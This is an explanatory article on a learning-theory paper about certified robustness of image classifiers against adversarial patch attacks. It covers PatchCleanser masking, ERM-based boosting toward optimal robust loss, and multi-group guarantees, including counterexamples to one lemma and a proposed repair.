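# Agnostic multi-robust learning using ERM, by Ahmadi, Blum, Montasser and Stangl

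## What problem does the paper address, and why does ordinary training fail?

*Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning using ERM* (2024), a learning theory paper by Saba Ahmadi, Avrim Blum, Omar Montasser and Kevin Stangl, studies how to protect classifiers from adversaries. A classifier is a program that labels inputs such as photographs, and an adversary alters the input to force a wrong label. Sometimes no available classifier withstands every alteration. The authors show how a learner can still compete with the best available classifier, using ordinary training as its only tool. They then extend the method to protect many groups of examples at once.

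The first version of the paper, *Certifiable (Multi)Robustness Against Patch Attacks Using ERM*, went online in March 2023 and covered one kind of attack on images and one defence against it. The second appeared in May 2024 at AISTATS, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics. Its abstract starts from the more general problem that the learner must get every possible alteration of an input right, while the attacker needs only one that causes a mistake. The image attack from the first version is still the easiest way to understand the definitions.

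### Patch attacks and robust loss

In a patch attack, the adversary picks a small region of an image and changes only the pixels inside it, to any values. A printed sticker on a road sign is a physical version. A square of 32 by 32 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 pixels in 37,249 positions. At each position, with 256 levels per colour channel, it can take about $10^{7398}$ different contents, so no learner can train on every possible attack.

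The theory therefore works with a shorter list. For an original input x, the perturbation set U(x) is a finite list of altered versions of x that the adversary may present, and k is the most versions that any such list contains. A classifier h fails on an example if it errs on at least one version in U(x). Its robust loss is the share of examples on which it fails:

$$\text{robust loss}(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,h(z) \neq y \text{ for some } z \in U(x)\,\big].$$

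One wrong version out of k costs exactly as much as k wrong versions. Most of the trouble below comes from this.

The learner chooses from a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers that its training procedure can return. For a neural network, H contains every network that some setting of the weights produces. OPT is the lowest robust loss that any single classifier in H achieves. The theory models training as an ERM (empirical risk minimization) oracle. This is a black box that takes labelled data, optionally with weights on the data points, and returns a classifier in H with the fewest (weighted) mistakes on those data. It does not take perturbation sets into account. A robust ERM oracle would minimise the robust loss on the data directly, but that is a much stronger requirement, and Ahmadi and colleagues aim to avoid it. Even the plain oracle is an idealisation, since gradient descent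 on a large network is not guaranteed to find a classifier with the fewest possible mistakes.

### How PatchCleanser shortens the adversary's list

A short list is useful against patches only if being right on the list guarantees being right on all the patched images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a way to get this guarantee for any image classifier, provided that the defender can bound the patch's size in advance.

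Their defence blanks out parts of the image with square masks. The set of masks must be covering, which means that wherever the patch sits, at least one mask hides all of it. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start every s pixels along each side of the image, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, so that a patch starting one pixel before the next mask still fits inside the current one. With the default of six mask positions per side, a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image gives a spacing of 33 pixels and 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image.

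Given an image that may carry a patch, the procedure first classifies the 36 copies with one mask each. If all the predictions agree, it outputs the common label. If they disagree, it checks each prediction that differs from the majority by keeping the mask that produced it and adding each mask in the set in turn as a second mask. If all of these two-mask predictions match the minority label, the procedure outputs that label; otherwise it moves on to the next minority prediction. If no minority label passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

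Xiang and colleagues prove that this procedure always labels an image correctly if the clean version passes a test they call two-mask correctness. An image passes if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may repeat the same mask, so the test includes single masks. Whatever patch an attacker adds to such an image, some mask hides it completely, and under that mask the patched and clean images are identical. At least one first-round prediction is therefore correct, so the predictions cannot all agree on a wrong label.

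A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round either, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label, which breaks the required agreement. The only other way to fail is to return a wrong majority label. But then the correct label is in the minority, and one of the first-round masks that produced it hides the patch. Adding any second mask to that copy leaves a patch-free image that the classifier labels correctly, so the procedure would already have stopped with the correct label. The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like, so the certificate holds even against an attacker who fully knows the defence and the network's weights.

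The order of two masks makes no difference, so the 36 masks can be applied in 630 pairs or singly, giving 666 masked versions of each image. These versions form U(x), so k = 666. They stand in for the patched images that the adversary presents, because a classifier that is right on all 666 gives a defence that is right on every patched version of the image. Certified accuracy, the usual measure in this field, is the share of test images that pass the two-mask test. It equals one minus the robust loss over these 666 versions.

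PatchCleanser was a large improvement over earlier defences. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, its best version classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. The best earlier defence in the PatchCleanser paper's comparison certified 26.0%. Later masking defences make different trade-offs. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, at 53.4% on ImageNet against 32-pixel patches. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% against a 2% patch, but its defence uses a single round of masking and a different decision rule, so that figure does not measure robust loss over the same 666 versions.

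Zhou and colleagues also point out a limit of earlier masking certificates. The certification test runs on clean images. If a patch fools the undefended classifier, the patched copy of a certified image always fails the test, because masking the patch changes the prediction. A certified accuracy of 62.1% therefore describes how the defence would perform across a test set under attack, but it does not let a user check whether a particular image is safe.

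### When no classifier is right on every version

PatchCleanser's proof covers each image that passes the test, but it doesn't show how to train a classifier so that many images pass. By default, Xiang and colleagues place two masks at random on each training image and then train as usual, which amounts to ERM on an augmented data set. They call the masking optional, but it raised one network's certified accuracy on photographs of house-number digits from 0.9% to 65.3%.

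ERM on augmented data works in the realizable setting, where some classifier in H has zero robust loss. That classifier makes no mistakes on a data set containing every version of every training example, so the ERM oracle must also return a classifier that makes none. The returned classifier therefore has zero robust loss on the training examples and, by standard theory, low robust loss on new examples if there is enough training data.

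In the agnostic setting, there may be no classifier in H with zero robust loss, so the learner aims for OPT, the lowest robust loss of any classifier in H. This is the usual meaning of "agnostic". *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) describes an agnostic learner as one that competes with the best predictor in a benchmark class.

There is good reason to expect the agnostic setting in patch defences. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) found test images in which two masks hide the whole object. No amount of training will certify those images with the same masks. The problem is worse when two classes differ only in a small detail. Suppose a 30 sign and a 50 sign look identical once a mask covers the digits. A classifier has to give the masked picture one label,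 so it gets at least one of the two signs wrong.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study ran PatchCleanser with 36 masks on German traffic signs in 43 classes, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. It used a small convolutional network and ResNet-50, a much larger standard one. After normal training, without masks, the networks recognised 97.9% and 99.2% of clean signs respectively, but the defence certified only 1.7% and 4.8%.

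A network can classify most of the 666 masked versions of a sign correctly and still miss the certificate because it fails on a few with central masks. For the smaller network, a mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four masks over the centre gave between 50% and 59%. That network certified none of the 651 speed-limit images in the test, since 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike without their digits.

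Saxena and colleagues then kept the defence the same but trained both networks on images covered by random pairs of its masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50, while the defence's accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points, respectively. The gains are too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution because the researchers tested on 2,000 of the 12,630 available images and trained each network once per setting.

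These figures give the robust loss of particular trained networks, whereas OPT is the lowest robust loss in the whole class. ResNet-50's robust loss on the test images fell from 95.2% to 40.0% with no change of architecture, so the normally trained network's loss was far above what its class could achieve. Some of the remaining 40% may come from signs that no classifier could recognise behind the masks, and some from training that could still improve. The study does not separate the two. Because a learner cannot assume that a perfect classifier exists, it needs a guarantee that is still useful when OPT is well above zero.

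### Why ERM can choose the wrong classifier

Ahmadi and colleagues show with a small example that ERM on the augmented data gives no such guarantee. The classifiers are thresholds on a line, each of which labels every point to the right of some cut-off positive and every point to the left negative. This hypothesis class is very simple, with a VC dimension of 1. VC dimension measures how rich a class is, and hence how much data is needed to learn it.

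With 20 original examples, ten of each label, and ten perturbations of each example, the augmented data set has 200 points. The following arrangement, from left to right, produces the losses in the paper's example: 91 negative points; all ten versions of a single positive example; nine negative points, one from each of nine different negative examples; and the remaining 90 positive points.

The ERM oracle returns the cut-off just after the 91 negative points, which misclassifies only the nine negative strays. Moving the cut-off to just after the strays would correct those nine mistakes but misclassify all ten versions of the one misplaced positive example. Every other cut-off also makes more than nine mistakes.

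The second cut-off makes one more mistake than the first but has a lower robust loss. The first cut-off's nine mistakes belong to nine different examples, so it errs on some version of 9 of the 20 examples, and its robust loss is 45%. The second cut-off's ten mistakes all belong to one example, so its robust loss is 1 out of 20, or 5%. No cut-off does better, because none can correctly classify both the strays and the misplaced positive example to their left. OPT is therefore 5%, and ERM returns the first cut-off, whose robust loss is nine times as high.

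The oracle worked correctly here. ERM minimizes the number of wrong points, while robust loss counts the examples with at least one wrong point, so ERM selects a predictor that makes nine mistakes on nine different examples over one that makes ten mistakes on a single example. More data would not help, because if the 20 examples are equally likely in the underlying distribution, a larger sample only reproduces the same proportions.

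In general, the robust loss of ERM's classifier on the training data is at most k times the lowest achievable there. This is because a classifier makes between one and k mistakes on the augmented data for each example it fails on, and ERM's classifier makes no more mistakes in total than the most robust one. The example comes close to this bound, with a factor of 9 where k is 10. In a larger version with 2n examples and n perturbations each, ERM's robust loss approaches one half as n grows, while OPT approaches zero. With PatchCleanser's 666 versions, the bound guarantees nothing once OPT is above about 0.15%, because it then exceeds 100%.

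The example rules out a general guarantee for masked training, but it doesn't show that masked training fails by such a factor on real networks. A deep network is far more flexible than a threshold, and training on randomly masked images helped enormously on traffic signs and house numbers. The example also shows a weakness of random masking, which is that it puts no extra emphasis on the versions the classifier currently gets wrong.

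Some practical evidence suggests that this pressure helps. Saha and colleagues replaced random masks with masks chosen to be nearly the worst for the current network, and certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 3% patch rose from 58.1% to 62.3%. They give no theorem about how close the result is to OPT. Ahmadi and colleagues prove one for a method that calls the ordinary ERM oracle repeatedly and changes the weights on the perturbed examples between calls.

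## How can repeated ordinary training produce a robust classifier?

The algorithm comes from *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, where Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) designed it for cases in which someone can tamper with a record before a classifier sees it. One of their examples is a manager who rounds an employee's working hours up or down to influence a bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues apply the same algorithm to masked images and prove a different guarantee for its output.

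### Training as a game

Feige and colleagues treat learning as a zero-sum game between a learner and an adversary, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. For each training example, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over the versions in U(x). The learner chooses a classifier from H, or a random mixture of several. The learner's loss is the probability that its classifier mislabels a version drawn from the adversary's distribution, averaged over the examples.

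Once the adversary's probabilities are known, the learner's best reply is the classifier with the lowest weighted error. This is exactly what an ERM oracle returns, so the learner can play the game with ordinary training. The adversary's moves follow a simple rule, which gives the whole algorithm:

1. Give every version of every example a weight of 1.
2. Divide each weight by the total weight of that example's versions, so that the weights of each example sum to 1.
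3. Call the ERM oracle on all the versions with these normalised weights, and keep the classifier it returns.
4. Multiply the weight of every version that this classifier gets wrong by 1 + η, where η is a positive number, and go back to step 2.

After T rounds there are T base hypotheses, one from each ERM call. In the version by Ahmadi and colleagues, the output is their majority vote. (Their printed pseudocode normalises the old weights instead of the updated ones. This is an indexing slip, and the 2015 paper has the correct order.)

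### Three rounds by hand

The threshold example where plain ERM failed shows how this works. The early cut-off misclassifies nine stray versions, one from each of nine examples, while the late cut-off misclassifies all ten versions of a single misplaced example.

With η = 0.5, the first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | Total weight of the nine strays | Weight of the misplaced example | Cut-off that ERM returns |
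|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | early |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.00 | late |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.00 | late |

In round 1 every version weighs 0.1, so getting the strays wrong gives the lower weighted error, and ERM makes the same bad choice as before. The update then raises each stray's raw weight from 1 to 1.5. The raw weights for its example now add up to 10.5, so the stray's share is 1.5/10.5, or about 0.143, and the nine strays together weigh 1.29. From then on, the late cut-off has the lower weighted error.

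The late cut-off gets all ten versions of the misplaced example wrong, so their weights all grow by the same factor and the normalisation cancels the growth. So every later call returns the late cut-off again. A vote over three rounds has two late cut-offs and one early one, and its robust loss is 5%, which equals OPT.

Normalising each example separately is essential here. With a single pool of weights, the misplaced example's weight would grow from 10 to 15 after round 2 and exceed the strays' 13.5. ERM would go back to the early cut-off in round 3 and alternate between the two cut-offs after that. A vote over any odd number of rounds would return the early cut-off, which has a robust loss of 45%.

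### The guarantee and its proof

The main theorem of Ahmadi and colleagues says that, with

$$T = \frac{32 \ln k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, the majority vote satisfies

$$\text{robust loss} \le 2\,\text{OPT} + \varepsilon$$

on new data with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number m of training examples is at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\text{vc}(H)\,\ln k \cdot T \ln T + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

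Here vc(H) is the VC dimension of H, and ε is the allowed extra error. Halving ε requires four times as many rounds. It also requires a little over sixteen times as much data, because the sample size depends on T as well as ε. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of training examples.

The proof first shows that the value of the game, which is the average loss when both sides play as well as they can, is at most OPT_S, the lowest robust loss that any classifier in H achieves on the training sample. If the learner always plays the classifier that achieves OPT_S, it loses at most 1 on each example where that classifier is not robust and nothing on the others, whatever the adversary does. Letting the learner mix classifiers cannot raise the value. In every round, the classifier that ERM returns also has a weighted error of at most OPT_S, because ERM does at least as well on that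 round's weights as the most robust classifier does.

This is not enough on its own, because the weights keep changing. Some version might be wrong in round after round while carrying little weight. To rule this out, take one example with k versions and follow its total weight before normalisation. The total starts at k. If a share $F_t$ of it sits on wrong versions in round t, the update multiplies the total by $1 + \eta F_t$. Now suppose that the base hypotheses get the example's worst version wrong in L of the T rounds. That version alone ends with a weight of $(1+\eta)^L$, which cannot exceed the total:

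$$(1+\eta)^L \le k \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1+\eta F_t).$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + a) lies between a − a² and a for any a ≥ 0, gives

$$L(1-\eta) \le \frac{\ln k}{\eta} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t.$$

The average of $F_t$ over the training examples is ERM's weighted error in round t, which is at most OPT_S. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\ln k / T}$, dividing by T and averaging over the examples therefore gives

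$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L_i}{T} \le \text{OPT}_S + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

The left side is the share of base hypotheses that err on an example's worst version, averaged over the examples. The result is a regret bound, which means it limits how much more the adversary could have gained by choosing, in hindsight, the best fixed version of each example.

A majority vote then combines the base hypotheses into one classifier. The vote can err on a version only if at least half of the base hypotheses do. It therefore fails only on examples with $L_i/T \ge 1/2$, and the share of such examples is at most twice the average above. The vote's robust loss on the training sample is thus at most $2\,\text{OPT}_S + 4\sqrt{\ln k/T}$.

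The published proof has a small error in its constants here. It bounds the regret term $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ by ε/4, but with T = 32 ln k/ε² the term is about 0.35ε. A bound of ε/4 requires T = 64 ln k/ε². The error is harmless because, even with the smaller T, the vote's excess on the training sample is about 0.71ε. The sample size is specified only up to a constant factor, so it can be increased enough to keep the remaining errors within the other 0.29ε.

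The proof must still show that a vote with low robust loss on the training sample also has low robust loss on new data, which depends on how rich the set of possible votes is. Votes of T classifiers from H have a VC dimension of order vc(H) · T ln T. Measuring robust loss instead of ordinary loss multiplies this by only about ln k, because m examples with k versions each make mk points, and a class of limited VC dimension can label mk points in a limited number of ways. Since T is proportional to ln k/ε², the product contains (ln k)²/ε². The standard sample-size bound divides this by another ε², so the sample size grows roughly as (ln k)²/ε⁴.

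Voting can incur almost the full factor of 2. Suppose there are 101 equally likely examples and 101 classifiers, each of which treats all versions of an example alike. The examples form a ring, and each classifier errs on a different run of 51 consecutive examples, so 51 classifiers err on each example. The classifiers are equally good and the weights never change, so an ERM oracle may return them in turn. OPT is 50.5%, but after a full cycle the majority vote is wrong on every example.

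### One classifier for every version

In 2015, Feige and colleagues proved that their learner's loss is at most OPT + ε, with no factor of 2. But the learner keeps the whole list of base hypotheses and draws one at random for each prediction, and the adversary must choose its version of the input before the draw.

Suppose that each example has three versions and that H contains three classifiers, each wrong on a different version of every example. Each classifier then has a robust loss of 100%. The algorithm returns each in turn, because each call raises the weight of the version that the last classifier got wrong. If the adversary chooses a version before the learner draws a classifier at random, the learner errs one time in three, but an adversary who chooses after the draw can always cause an error. The majority vote is right on every version, since only one of the three classifiers errs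 on any given version. A vote need not belong to H, so it can do better or worse than OPT.

PatchCleanser needs this stronger property because its certificate requires one classifier to be correct on all 666 masked versions of an image. Drawing a new classifier for each masked copy would not help. Even if each draw had only a 1% chance of error, independently of the others, the 666 predictions would all be correct only about 0.1% of the time. Ahmadi and colleagues accept the factor of 2 to get a single fixed classifier that the certificate can use.

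Ahmadi et al. also list infinite hypothesis classes among their additions. The sample size in the 2015 paper grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers in H, so its bound doesn't cover infinite classes, such as thresholds on a line. But Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, had already replaced the logarithm with the VC dimension for the random mixture. Their sample size is of order (k log k · vc(H) + log(1/δ))/ε². The bound for the majority vote depends much less on k, with (ln k)² in place of k log k, but more on ε.

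### Merging several perturbation sets

The theorem makes no assumption about where the versions in U(x) come from. A defender who worries about several kinds of alteration can therefore put all the versions into one list and run the same algorithm. If the separate lists have at most $k_1, \dots, k_r$ versions, the merged list has at most $k_1 + \dots + k_r$, and the number of rounds becomes

$$T = \frac{32 \ln(k_1 + \dots + k_r)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

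Merging lists adds few rounds because T grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Adding a second list of 666 versions to PatchCleanser's 666 increases T by about 11%, and merging ten lists of that size increases it by about 35%. However, the data set in each ERM call grows in proportion to the merged list, and OPT may rise because the best classifier in H now has to be right on every version from every list.

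### What it would cost, and what practitioners do

For PatchCleanser's 666 versions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 20,800 rounds. Each round is a complete training run on every version of every image. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so each run would use about 866 million masked images, and one pass through them would take as long as 666 ordinary passes. Using the finished vote would require storing 20,800 copies of ResNet-50, which takes about 2 terabytes at four bytes per parameter, and making nearly 14 million predictions to certify each image.

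The guarantee would still be modest. With ε = 0.1, it gives no information once OPT reaches 45%. On German traffic signs, one ResNet-50 trained on masked images already has a robust loss of 40%, and the theorem guarantees a lower loss only if OPT is below 15%. This is still far more useful than the bound for plain ERM. It is also a worst-case bound, so real runs might need far fewer rounds; the hand-worked example needed three.

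The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how many rounds a real network would need. Ahmadi and colleagues call the result a "theoretical proof-of-concept" and say that it is not a firm recommendation to use boosting (combining reweighted classifiers in this way) with neural networks. They doubt that networks with such large capacity would benefit. Their doubt is reasonable, because if a network can memorise every masked version of its training images, the first ERM call already returns a classifier with zero robust loss on the training sample. Reweighting then has nothing left to correct, and the remaining errors are on new images.

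Practical methods also concentrate on difficult versions but train only one network. For each training image, Greedy Cutout, the 2023 method of Saha and colleagues, tries all 36 masks one at a time, keeps the one that gives the current network the highest loss, and then tries each of the other 35 together with it. This takes 71 predictions instead of 666. A faster variant starts with nine larger masks, searches only the four smaller masks inside the worst one, and needs 26 predictions. The network then trains on the images with the chosen masks applied, in a single fine-tuning run of ten epochs (passes through the data).

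In terms of the game, the adversary puts all its weight on one version, and the learner responds with a small training step instead of a full ERM call. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a ResNet trained with the 26-prediction search reached 84.3% certified accuracy against a 2.4% patch, compared with 77.1% when trained with random masks. Searching all 666 combinations gave 85.1%. For a vision transformer, another type of network, the full search did worse than the 26-prediction search, at 89.5% against 92.0%. Always training on the worst version is therefore not reliably the best policy, although these results do not show whether spreading the weight, as the 2015 algorithm does, would be better.

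The traffic-sign study by Saxena and colleagues uses a still simpler method. It draws one mask of each pair from the central 16 positions at least half of the time, without searching for bad masks. One training run of 30 epochs produced the ResNet-50 with 40% robust loss. When the researchers attacked the signs with actual patches, the defended network's accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 74.6% after normal training. Those patches targeted the network without its defence, so an attacker who took the defence into account might reduce accuracy further.

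Another option is to make the classifier's task easier by changing the list of versions. CertMask, a 2025 defence by Lyu and colleagues, applies one mask at a time, and the masks are placed so that six different ones hide each possible patch. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, each mask covers under 5% of the image, whereas two of PatchCleanser's masks can cover 16%. Lyu and colleagues fine-tune their networks with ordinary random masking and report higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser at every patch size they tested. Against a 3% patch on ImageNet, CertMask reaches 74.0% and PatchCleanser 59.0%.

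The number of predictions CertMask makes grows linearly with the number of masks, not quadratically. But it needs many masks when they are small. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting needs at least 1,176, more than PatchCleanser's 666 combinations. When the predictions disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times, so its guarantee holds only if no patch can make a wrong label appear exactly six times.

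## How does the method protect many groups at once, and does the proof hold?

A classifier can have a low robust loss over a whole population but a high one on some part of it. Ahmadi and colleagues give two reasons to guard against this. First, an adversary might target one demographic group, which a classifier with a good average could leave exposed. Second, errors can cluster in time. A self-driving car might cope with a robust loss of 1% over the frames of a video if the failures are scattered, but not if they are adjacent. In a ten-minute drive filmed at 30 frames per second, 1% is 180 frames, or six seconds in a row. If each stretch of nearby frames counts as a group, low loss on every group rules this out.

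The paper therefore looks for one classifier with low robust loss on every group at once. (A similarly named paper, *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu and colleagues, 2024), deals with corrupted data, which is a different problem.)

### A benchmark for the worst group

Let $G_1, \dots, G_g$ be groups of examples, defined by the inputs and not by their labels, and let $\ell_j(h)$ be the robust loss of classifier h on group $G_j$. The benchmark is the lowest worst-group robust loss that any single classifier in H achieves:

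$$\text{OPT}_{\max} = \min_{h \in H}\, \max_{j}\, \ell_j(h).$$

This can favour a different classifier from OPT. Suppose H contains only two classifiers, A and B, and there are two groups, one much larger than the other.

| Classifier | Robust loss on the large group (90% of examples) | Robust loss on the small group (10%) | Overall robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| B | 12% | 14% | 12.2% |

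A achieves OPT, which is 3.8%, while B achieves OPT_max, which is 14%. Aiming for OPT_max instead of OPT raises the loss on most of the population by ten percentage points and lowers it on the small group by six.

Ahmadi and colleagues define three versions of the goal:

- A classifier is multi-robust if its robust loss on every group is at most OPT_max + ε.
- A classifier is β-multi-robust if its robust loss on every group is at most β(OPT_max + ε).
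- A list of classifiers is multi-robust on average if, for every group, the mean of their robust losses is at most OPT_max + ε. One member of the list may do badly on a group if the others make up for it.

The hardest group sets the benchmark for all the others. If one group consists of speed-limit signs that look alike when masked, OPT_max is high, and the guarantee for every easier group is loose.

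### Reweighting the groups

The paper's Algorithm 2 puts an outer loop around the single-population algorithm:

1. Give each of the g groups a weight of 1/g.
2. Split each group's weight equally among its examples.
3. Run the single-population algorithm on the weighted examples for T′ = 36 ln k/ε² rounds, and keep the majority vote $h_t$ that it returns.
4. Multiply the weight of each group by $1 - \delta(1 - \ell_j(h_t))$, rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, and go back to step 2.

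The outer loop runs for T = 9 ln g/ε² rounds, with δ = $\sqrt{\ln g / T}$ = ε/3. Before the weights are rescaled, a group on which $h_t$ never fails has its weight multiplied by 1 − δ, while a group on which it always fails keeps its weight. Groups that the current vote handles well therefore have less influence on the next vote.

In an example with classifiers A and B, suppose each treats all versions of an example alike, so the inner algorithm returns whichever has the lower weighted loss, and suppose δ = 0.5 to speed things up. In round 1 the groups have equal weight, and the algorithm picks A, whose weighted loss is 11% against 13% for B. The update multiplies the large group's weight by 0.51 and the small group's by 0.60, which raises the small group's share from 50% to 54%. The algorithm picks A for three more rounds. By round 5 the small group's share has reached 66%, where A's weighted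 loss is 13.8% and B's is 13.3%, so the algorithm switches to B and keeps picking it. A vote over nine rounds contains five copies of B and four of A, and its worst-group loss is 14%, which equals OPT_max.

The paper states two guarantees for the training data. Theorem 8 says that the T votes are multi-robust on average, so that for every group

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_j(h_t) \le \text{OPT}_{\max} + \varepsilon.$$

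A system that draws one of the votes at random for each example then has an expected robust loss of at most OPT_max + ε on every group. Theorem 10 bounds the robust loss of a single fixed classifier, the majority vote over the T votes, by 2(OPT_max + ε) on every group. As in the single-population theorem, the bound doubles because a majority vote can fail whenever half of its members do.

Both theorems also cover overlapping groups. If an image belongs to three groups, the learner makes three copies and puts one in each. Any classifier fails on all the copies or on none, so its loss on each group stays the same, and so does OPT_max. Copying could multiply the data set by as much as g, but the learner can get the same result by keeping one copy and giving it the sum of the weights that its groups would assign to it:

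$$p_i = \sum_{j:\, x_i \in G_j} \frac{P_j}{|G_j|},$$

where $P_j$ is the current weight of group j.

### A missing factor of 2

Theorems 8 and 10 both depend on Lemma 6, which bounds the robust loss of the vote $h_t$ in a single outer round. The bound is OPT_max + ε/3 after T′ inner rounds, where the loss is averaged over the groups with their current weights. If the lemma holds, the rest of the argument is sound. By a standard result on multiplicative weights, no group's mean loss over the T rounds exceeds the weighted mean by more than 2ε/3, which gives Theorem 8. Theorem 10 then follows by counting how many of the votes fail on each example.

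Lemma 6 is false. The check, counterexamples and repairs below are original to this reference. The paper's proceedings page listed no erratum in February 2026, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere.

The inner algorithm controls the share of base hypotheses that err on an example's worst version. The proof of Lemma 6 uses this share as an upper bound on the error of their majority vote. But the correct bound is twice the share, and the paper's proof of the single-population theorem includes that factor of 2.

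A group of ten examples is a counterexample to Lemma 6. Every classifier in H is correct on seven easy examples. H contains three classifiers, and each errs on a different two of the three remaining, hard examples. Each has a robust loss of 20%, so OPT_max is 20%. Each classifier gets either all versions of an example right or all of them wrong, so reweighting the versions doesn't change its loss. The three classifiers therefore tie in every round, and the ERM oracle may return them in turn. Two-thirds of the base hypotheses then err on each hard example, so the majority vote errs on all three. Its robust loss is 30%, while the bound in Lemma 6 is 20% + ε/3.

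Theorem 8 fails on the same example when there are two groups, each a copy of it. The second group is needed because with only one, ln g is zero and the outer loop never runs. With two identical groups, the group weights never change, and every outer round can return a vote with a robust loss of 30% on both groups. The mean is then also 30%, which exceeds OPT_max + ε for any ε below 10%.

This example is consistent with Theorem 10, since 30% is less than twice 20%, but a larger one contradicts it. Suppose two identical groups each have 40 examples. Nine examples in each group are hard, and they form a three-by-three grid. H contains nine classifiers, one for each cell of the grid. Each classifier errs only on the four hard examples outside its cell's row and column, so OPT_max is 4 out of 40, or 10%. All nine classifiers are again tied.

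Suppose the oracle returns only the three classifiers of a single row, in turn, during each outer round, then moves to the next row for the next round. For each hard example outside the current row, two of the three classifiers err, so that round's vote fails on six examples, or 15%. Over three outer rounds, each hard example lies outside the current row twice, so the final vote over the three rounds' votes fails on all nine, or 22.5%. Theorem 10 gives a bound of 20% + 2ε, so the theorem is false for any ε below 1.25%.

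Restoring the missing factor in the published argument gives bounds of 2(OPT_max + ε) in Theorem 8 and 4(OPT_max + ε) in Theorem 10. The factor of 4 cannot be lowered much for the algorithm as published. In a 101 by 101 grid where every example is hard and each classifier errs on a 51 by 51 block of cells (wrapping round at the edges), OPT_max is only 25.5%, but the same trick produces a final vote that is always wrong.

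How much this matters in practice depends partly on how the oracle breaks ties. In the ten-example case, an oracle that broke ties at random would, over many rounds, almost certainly give the same 30%. The grid case requires unlucky tie-breaking, because with random ties only about four in nine base hypotheses would err on any hard example, and the votes would almost certainly get everything right. But a theorem about a black-box oracle has to hold for every way of breaking ties.

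### Repairing the guarantee

The bound in Theorem 10 can be restored with two changes to the algorithm. Write $h_{t,s}$ for the base hypothesis from inner round s of outer round t. For each example, let

$$a_t(x,y) = \max_{z \in U(x)} \frac{1}{T'} \sum_{s=1}^{T'} \mathbf{1}[h_{t,s}(z) \neq y],$$

which is the share of that round's base hypotheses that err on the example's worst version. Let $A_{t,j}$ be the average of $a_t$ over group j. The repaired algorithm uses $A_{t,j}$ in place of $\ell_j(h_t)$ when it updates the group weights. At the end it takes one majority vote over all T × T′ base hypotheses instead of a vote of votes.

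The proof takes three steps. The regret bound for the inner algorithm also holds when the examples have unequal weights, as Lemma 5 of the paper shows, and T′ = 36 ln k/ε² makes its error term ε/3. Since some classifier in H has a robust loss of at most OPT_max on every group, and hence on any weighted average of groups,

$$\sum_{j} P_j^t A_{t,j} \le \text{OPT}_{\max} + \frac{\varepsilon}{3}.$$

The multiplicative-weights result adds at most 2ε/3, so for every group

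$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,j} \le \text{OPT}_{\max} + \varepsilon.$$

Finally, the single vote fails on an example only if at least half of all the base hypotheses err on the same version z. The share that err on z is at most the mean of $a_t(x,y)$ over the outer rounds, so the vote can fail only when this mean is at least 1/2. If the mean averages at most OPT_max + ε over a group's examples, it can reach 1/2 on at most a fraction 2(OPT_max + ε) of them, which is the bound in Theorem 10.

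The update has to use errors on a single worst version because those are the errors the inner algorithm controls. The average robust loss of the base hypotheses can be far higher, as it is for the three classifiers that each err on a different version of every example.

On the three-by-three grid, the repaired algorithm classifies every example correctly, even with the unlucky oracle. All nine classifiers appear equally often over three outer rounds, so about four in nine are wrong on each hard example, and a single majority vote over all the classifiers is correct.

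The repair proves only part of Theorem 8. It gives OPT_max + ε for a base hypothesis drawn at random, provided that the adversary chooses its version before the draw. The theorem as stated requires the same bound even if the adversary chooses afterwards.

### New data and rare groups

Theorems 12 and 13 extend the guarantees from the training sample to new examples. For a group that makes up a share q of the population, Theorem 13 bounds the robust loss of the final vote by

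$$\Big(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{q}\Big) \cdot 2(\text{OPT}_{\max} + \varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{q},$$

with OPT_max measured on the training sample. Theorem 12 gives the same expression without the 2 for the average over the T votes. It rests on Theorem 8, so it needs the missing factor as well. Theorem 13 holds for the repaired algorithm, because a single vote over all the base hypotheses is about as rich a classifier, in VC dimension, as a vote of votes.

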